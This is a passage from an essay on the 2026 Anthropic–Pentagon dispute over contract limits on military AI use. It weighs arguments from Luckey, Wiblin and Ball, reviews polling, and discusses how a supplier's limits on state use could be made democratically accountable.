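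In his farewell address of January 1961, President Eisenhower warned that federal money might come to dominate the country's scholars, and that public policy might become "the captive of a scientific-technological elite". *Speaking Out against Socially Destructive Technologies* points out that Wiener had raised similar concerns years earlier. Eisenhower's warning about the military and the arms industry attracted more attention. In December 1961, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Case Against Our Armed Forces* described the new scrutiny of the military that followed the speech.

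Experts can capture policy by supplying a tool as well as by withholding one. Like the scientists who refused to work on the atomic bomb, Vannevar Bush was unelected, but he had far more influence over the bomb than any of them did.

In March 2026 Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons company Anduril, made much the same objection to Anthropic's limits. Wiblin summarises Luckey's argument that even a simple term, such as a ban on targeting innocent civilians, requires someone to decide who counts as a civilian and what counts as targeting. Luckey thinks elected leaders should make those decisions, whoever is in the White House. Angelo (2026), in *Palmer Luckey says Silicon Valley has the Pentagon all wrong*, quotes him as saying that people who want defence companies to go beyond what the law requires in choosing their customers want a "corporatocracy". Luckey could be right even though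 Anduril competes for Pentagon contracts and may gain when the Pentagon turns away suppliers that set conditions.

He is right that no contract can settle such questions in advance. But the laws of war use the same vague words, and armies manage to work with them. The issue is who decides what the words mean. If the Department does, an elected government still makes the judgement, and the company can only complain or sue. But a company executive makes it if an officer has to phone the company for an exception, as Michael says Anthropic's leaders proposed in December 2025.

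Luckey also conflates two kinds of government order when he says he will follow whatever Washington tells him about whom he "can and cannot sell to". A law against selling to an enemy only forbids a sale, whereas a duty to sell to the Pentagon on any terms it likes would force a company to make one. A company can consistently accept the ban and reject the duty.

Luckey's practical objection is better. In Axios' *Luckey says Pentagon could have been "more forceful" against Anthropic* (2026), he describes planners having to check each operation against five companies' versions of the same limit. This is a good argument for a common rule, which Congress or the Department could write, but not for no rule. Luckey also said that somebody could probably have got equivalent policies by raising them more tactfully. If so, the limits were compatible with elected control, and Anthropic's mistake was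 how it asked for them.

### Wiblin's and Ball's replies

Wiblin replies that Luckey uses "believe in democracy" to mean two different things, that an elected government may decide what its army does and that every citizen and company must help. Wiblin argues that the second does not follow from the first. In his view, people in a democracy must be free to turn down work they oppose, while countries such as China and North Korea don't let people refuse.

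He also denies that people who want more government oversight of AI must support the Pentagon. Someone can think that a city should control what gets built and still object when the mayor blocks all new housing.

Wiblin is less convincing when he suggests that a far-sighted defence secretary might welcome contractual limits because they would restrain a less scrupulous successor. Voters may have elected the president who appointed that successor because they wanted a different policy. Constitutions also bind future governments, but adopting one normally requires a public procedure, while a contract needs only an official's signature.

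Dean Ball, who advised the Trump White House on AI in 2025, takes a middle position in Hyperdimensional's *Clawed*. He distinguishes technical limits from policy limits. A manufacturer may say it has not certified a fighter jet above a certain altitude and that flying higher breaches the warranty, but it would be stranger for the manufacturer to forbid the air force to fly higher. Ball thinks Anthropic's terms felt more like policy limits, and that companies probably should not set such terms and the military probably should not accept them.

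Anthropic's practical objection to autonomous weapons is close to a technical limit, but its objection to mass surveillance is one of principle and plainly a policy limit. Ball partly recognises this difference between the two limits.

Ball still thinks the government behaved much worse than Anthropic. The government could have cancelled the contract, said publicly that it would not accept policy limits, and written a procurement rule to keep such limits out of its contractors' agreements with their suppliers. Instead it threatened to ruin the company. Ball compares this to the military demanding everyone's Google search history and threatening to designate Google a supply chain risk if Google objected.

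Cancelling the contract would have left the Pentagon in charge of its operations and Anthropic in charge of its product. But it would not have protected Americans from either use, since another supplier could have accepted the Pentagon's terms. Ball wants protections in law, but calls passing a law "increasingly a joke" in contemporary America. He therefore understands why people look for other methods, and he warns against equating democratic control with government control.

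### What the public wants

Wiblin also appeals to public opinion, citing a March 2026 poll for *The Economist*. For every American who wanted the military to be free to use AI tools as it likes, almost two favoured letting the companies set limits. YouGov (2026), which conducted the poll, reports more support for limits than opposition to them.

The most detailed results come from a survey that Morning Consult ran on 25 February, the day before Amodei's public refusal. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, published them in *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026). The campaign group Demand Progress (2026) asked about compulsion in early March. The Straits Times' *More than half of the US says AI likely to harm them* (2026) reports a Quinnipiac University poll from mid-March.

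| Poll | People asked | Question, in substance | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITIF | 1,976 adults | May AI companies restrict uses such as domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, or must they give the military full access? | May restrict 53%, must give access 29% |
| ITIF | The same | Is penalising Anthropic government overreach, or necessary for national security? | Overreach 47%, necessary 29% |
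| ITIF | The same | Should the government use emergency laws to make AI companies comply? | Oppose 45%, support 35% |
| Demand Progress | 1,251 likely voters | Should the government be able to compel unrestricted access for military operations? | No 53% |
| Demand Progress | The same | Should it be able to force access for analysing citizens' personal data? | No 66% |
| Quinnipiac, in The Straits Times | 1,397 adults | Should the military use AI to select targets? | A slight majority oppose, 36% support |

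Public support for letting companies limit how the government uses their products depends heavily on how the question is worded. According to the memo published by ITIF (2026), 65 per cent of Republicans agreed that companies have a responsibility to set limits even if the government wants to use their products differently. When the alternative was that companies should be "required to provide the military with full access to ensure national security", 43 per cent of Republicans favoured letting them restrict uses. Among Democrats support fell less, from 73 to 58 per cent.

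That second question also left out Ball's answer, that a company is free to set terms and the military is free to reject them and buy from someone else. People who chose "allowed to restrict" may have meant only that.

Several other polls had similar results. Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) found that nearly half of 1,541 registered voters sided with Anthropic over Hegseth. ARI (2026), an advocacy group that wants rules for military AI, reported that three quarters of Americans support limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons. But people who support limits may not want companies to set them. In September, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans tended not to trust AI companies to manage AI responsibly on their own, and thought companies and the government should share responsibility for it.

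The polls are good evidence that Luckey does not speak for most Americans when he says these decisions should be "in the hands of the people". But they cannot give Anthropic authority over the military, just as a poll in the Pentagon's favour would not have obliged Anthropic's engineers to build weapons.

### Three claims about rights

People on both sides treat three different claims as one: that builders may decline to take part, that they may set conditions for a buyer, and that they may decide for everyone.

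Someone who declines to take part decides only what she will do herself, and needs no public authority for that. Ridenour's objection therefore does not apply to Wiener's refusal to send his missile paper. The government was still free to supply it, as Wiener (1947) pointed out. Democracies sometimes override the right to refuse, for example by conscripting soldiers, but they do so by law and often exempt conscientious objectors.

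A company has a weaker claim to refuse work than a person does because it has no conscience. The law already requires some businesses, such as electricity suppliers, to serve almost anyone who pays. But a company's engineers have consciences, and if the company could never turn down a customer, they might have to resign to avoid the work.

A builder who sets conditions on a sale needs the buyer's agreement. When the buyer is the state, the official who signs the contract gives those conditions public authority. The Defense Department accepted Anthropic's two limits under President Biden and again under President Trump, so for about two years officials who answered to elected presidents consented to them. Amodei could decide on his own only whether to sell. The limits needed the Department's agreement, which it decided in 2026 to stop giving. This counts against Thompson's complaint, in a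 passage quoted by Noahpinion, that an unaccountable Amodei "can unilaterally restrict" how the government uses Claude.

A builder decides for everyone when other people are affected by the choice and cannot reject it or go elsewhere. Hall did this when he gave the Soviet Union the design of the atomic bomb. Musk came close to doing the same near Crimea, because Ukraine had no other network to use. Nobody should have this power without public authority, however good their intentions.

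Breit's committee of 1940 is an intermediate case. An author who holds back a paper decides only for himself, but the committee was deciding for nearly all of American physics. The journal editors had agreed to this, but the committee had no legal authority. The emergency made its role easier to justify, as did Breit's intention to publish the papers eventually.

Companies can seek public authority for the limits they place on state use of their technology by asking Congress to make those limits law. If Congress agrees, the limits bind every supplier, and voters know whom to blame for them.

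### When the answer changes

A builder who refuses to help the government break the law is not overriding the voters, who never authorised officials to act illegally. In theory, a contract for "any lawful use" excludes illegal uses. But in an interview published by the Hoover Institution (2026), Ball says the administration's position is that it decides what is lawful until a court stops it. Astral Codex Ten's *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic* makes the harsher claim that Hegseth's department has basically ignored the law from the start. Hegseth told senators in May, "We follow the law and humans make decisions."

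Suppliers often lack the information to settle this sort of dispute. In February 2026 American missiles hit a girls' school in Minab, Iran, and killed more than 150 people. According to Mother Jones' *Killer AI is already here* (2026), much of the American coverage was about whether the military had used Claude to choose the target. Anthropic could not read the Department's prompts, so it might not have been able to tell from its own records. Without such facts, a company can still refuse a whole category of use beforehand, but it can't reliably judge particular operations.

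The law may also lag behind the technology. Amodei makes this complaint about the personal data that agencies can buy without a warrant, and Ball gives the example of the locations that weather apps collect and sell. In many areas of national security law, buying and analysing such data does not count as surveillance. Until recently, agencies had too few analysts to examine more than a small number of people this way. AI could do the work of millions of analysts, so a practice that was tolerable on a small scale could become mass surveillance without any change in the law.

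In April 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have stopped police and intelligence agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a warrant to get, but the Senate never passed it. Chatham House's *Anthropic’s feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) describes the dispute as a sign of gridlock in governing AI.

A company can reasonably withhold its technology from a use that the legislature has not yet addressed. If Congress then debates that use and permits it, the company may still decline to take part, but it can no longer claim to be filling a gap in the law. The case is harder if Congress never decides, because a temporary private limit could become permanent without anyone voting for it.

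The case for public control is strongest when the builder is the only supplier, because the builder's conditions then apply in practice to everything the state does with the technology. Ball says that until shortly before the dispute, Claude was the only language model available for classified work. Anthropic's conditions therefore came close to deciding for the whole Department, but only until the Department approved other models. When there is only one supplier, the state can fairly ask for long notice or pay for a second supplier. In a real emergency, it can use a law that provides for compensation and lets a judge review the order.

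### How could withholding be made answerable?

Builders who withhold a tool can make themselves more accountable, first by stating their limits before anyone depends on it. In the statement excerpted in Daily Nous' *Anthropic’s Statement on the Department of War’s Demands*, Amodei says that Anthropic never objected to particular operations or tried to limit use "in an ad hoc manner". Its two limits were in the contract the Department signed. At Sevastopol, by contrast, the Ukrainians apparently learned where Starlink stopped working when their drones lost the signal. But a published limit does little to make a company accountable if the company can drop it at will, as Google did with its promise about weapons.

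The limits should also be narrow enough for an outsider to tell whether someone has crossed them. Wiener's refusal to publish anything that might help irresponsible militarists was too broad, because only he could say what it covered. Anthropic's limits were much narrower, but "mass surveillance" still needs a definition. Ball concedes that its legal meaning differs from the ordinary one, which Anthropic was relying on.

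A supplier should give the buyer enough notice to find a replacement. The six months allowed for replacing Claude may be too short for some military uses, since by mid-March Michael was already saying the Department would make exceptions for sensitive operations that still needed Claude after the deadline.

Someone other than the two parties should be able to decide whether a use falls within the agreed limits. A small, jointly chosen panel with security clearances could examine the records in secret and give a ruling. This would partly meet Luckey's objection, because no executive would be interpreting the contract during a war. It would also make the limits easier to enforce, since Anthropic had no way to find out about a breach. Officials might still refuse to let outsiders review military operations, and a panel would be too slow for decisions in combat. The public may support some kind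 of outside check, since Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 86 per cent in favour of independent safety standards for AI companies.

The most accountable limit is one that a legislature has written into law. Schneier on Security's *Don’t Bet That the Pentagon—or Anthropic—Is Acting in the Public Interest* argues that the public needs new legal restrictions on mass surveillance or autonomous warfare if it finds them unacceptable. It also argues that people who dislike the government forcing companies to give way should strengthen procurement law. A statute would also solve Luckey's patchwork problem and apply to whichever supplier replaced Anthropic.

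The Defense Department has had its own policy on autonomous weapons since 2012. It called for designs that let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The phrase does not specify how much judgement is appropriate, and a defence secretary can rewrite the policy without a vote in Congress. A law would have to be more precise, for example by stating whether a person must approve each target or only the mission. On surveillance, it would have to cover data that agencies buy as well as data they collect.

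Some of the pressure on Congress in 2026 concerned how the government treats suppliers. In early March a bipartisan group of former defence and intelligence officials asked Congress to investigate Anthropic's designation, according to ARI. The House committee bill on the Defense Production Act would narrow the government's power to put its own orders first. Such protections would make it safer for suppliers to refuse, but would not stop a willing supplier from helping with mass surveillance. In the Morning Consult survey, 49 per cent favoured researching AI-controlled weapons without deploying them and 21 per cent favoured deployment, so a ban on deployment might find support.

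### To whom do the deciders answer?

Hegseth answers to an elected president, and the Senate confirmed both him and Michael. Congress can question them and cut their budget, and judges can overrule them. Voters have no comparable way to hold Amodei accountable. But they can hold officials accountable only for actions they know about, and much military use of AI is secret. In a September 2026 poll reported by Mother Jones, only 8 per cent of Americans had heard "a lot" about the military's use of AI in the war with Iran.

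Amodei answers to Anthropic's board. The company is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must by law balance profit against a stated public purpose. In 2023 it announced that a trust, whose members hold no shares in the company, would choose a growing number of the directors. The trust can protect the company's purpose from investors who want it to take every contract, but it does not make the company answerable to the public, because the trustees choose their own successors.

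Since Anthropic's shares began trading in November, anyone who can afford one can become a shareholder. Under Delaware law, shareholders with a large enough stake can sue the directors of a public benefit corporation for neglecting its public purpose, but the members of the public who are supposed to benefit cannot. Shareholders may care more about lost revenue than about surveillance, and those who can afford more shares get more votes.

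Staff can pressure managers by threatening to leave, and customers can take their business elsewhere. Google's employees changed its policy this way in 2018 but failed in 2026. Staff are a small and unrepresentative group, so a company that obeyed its engineers would be no more answerable to voters than one that obeyed its chief executive.
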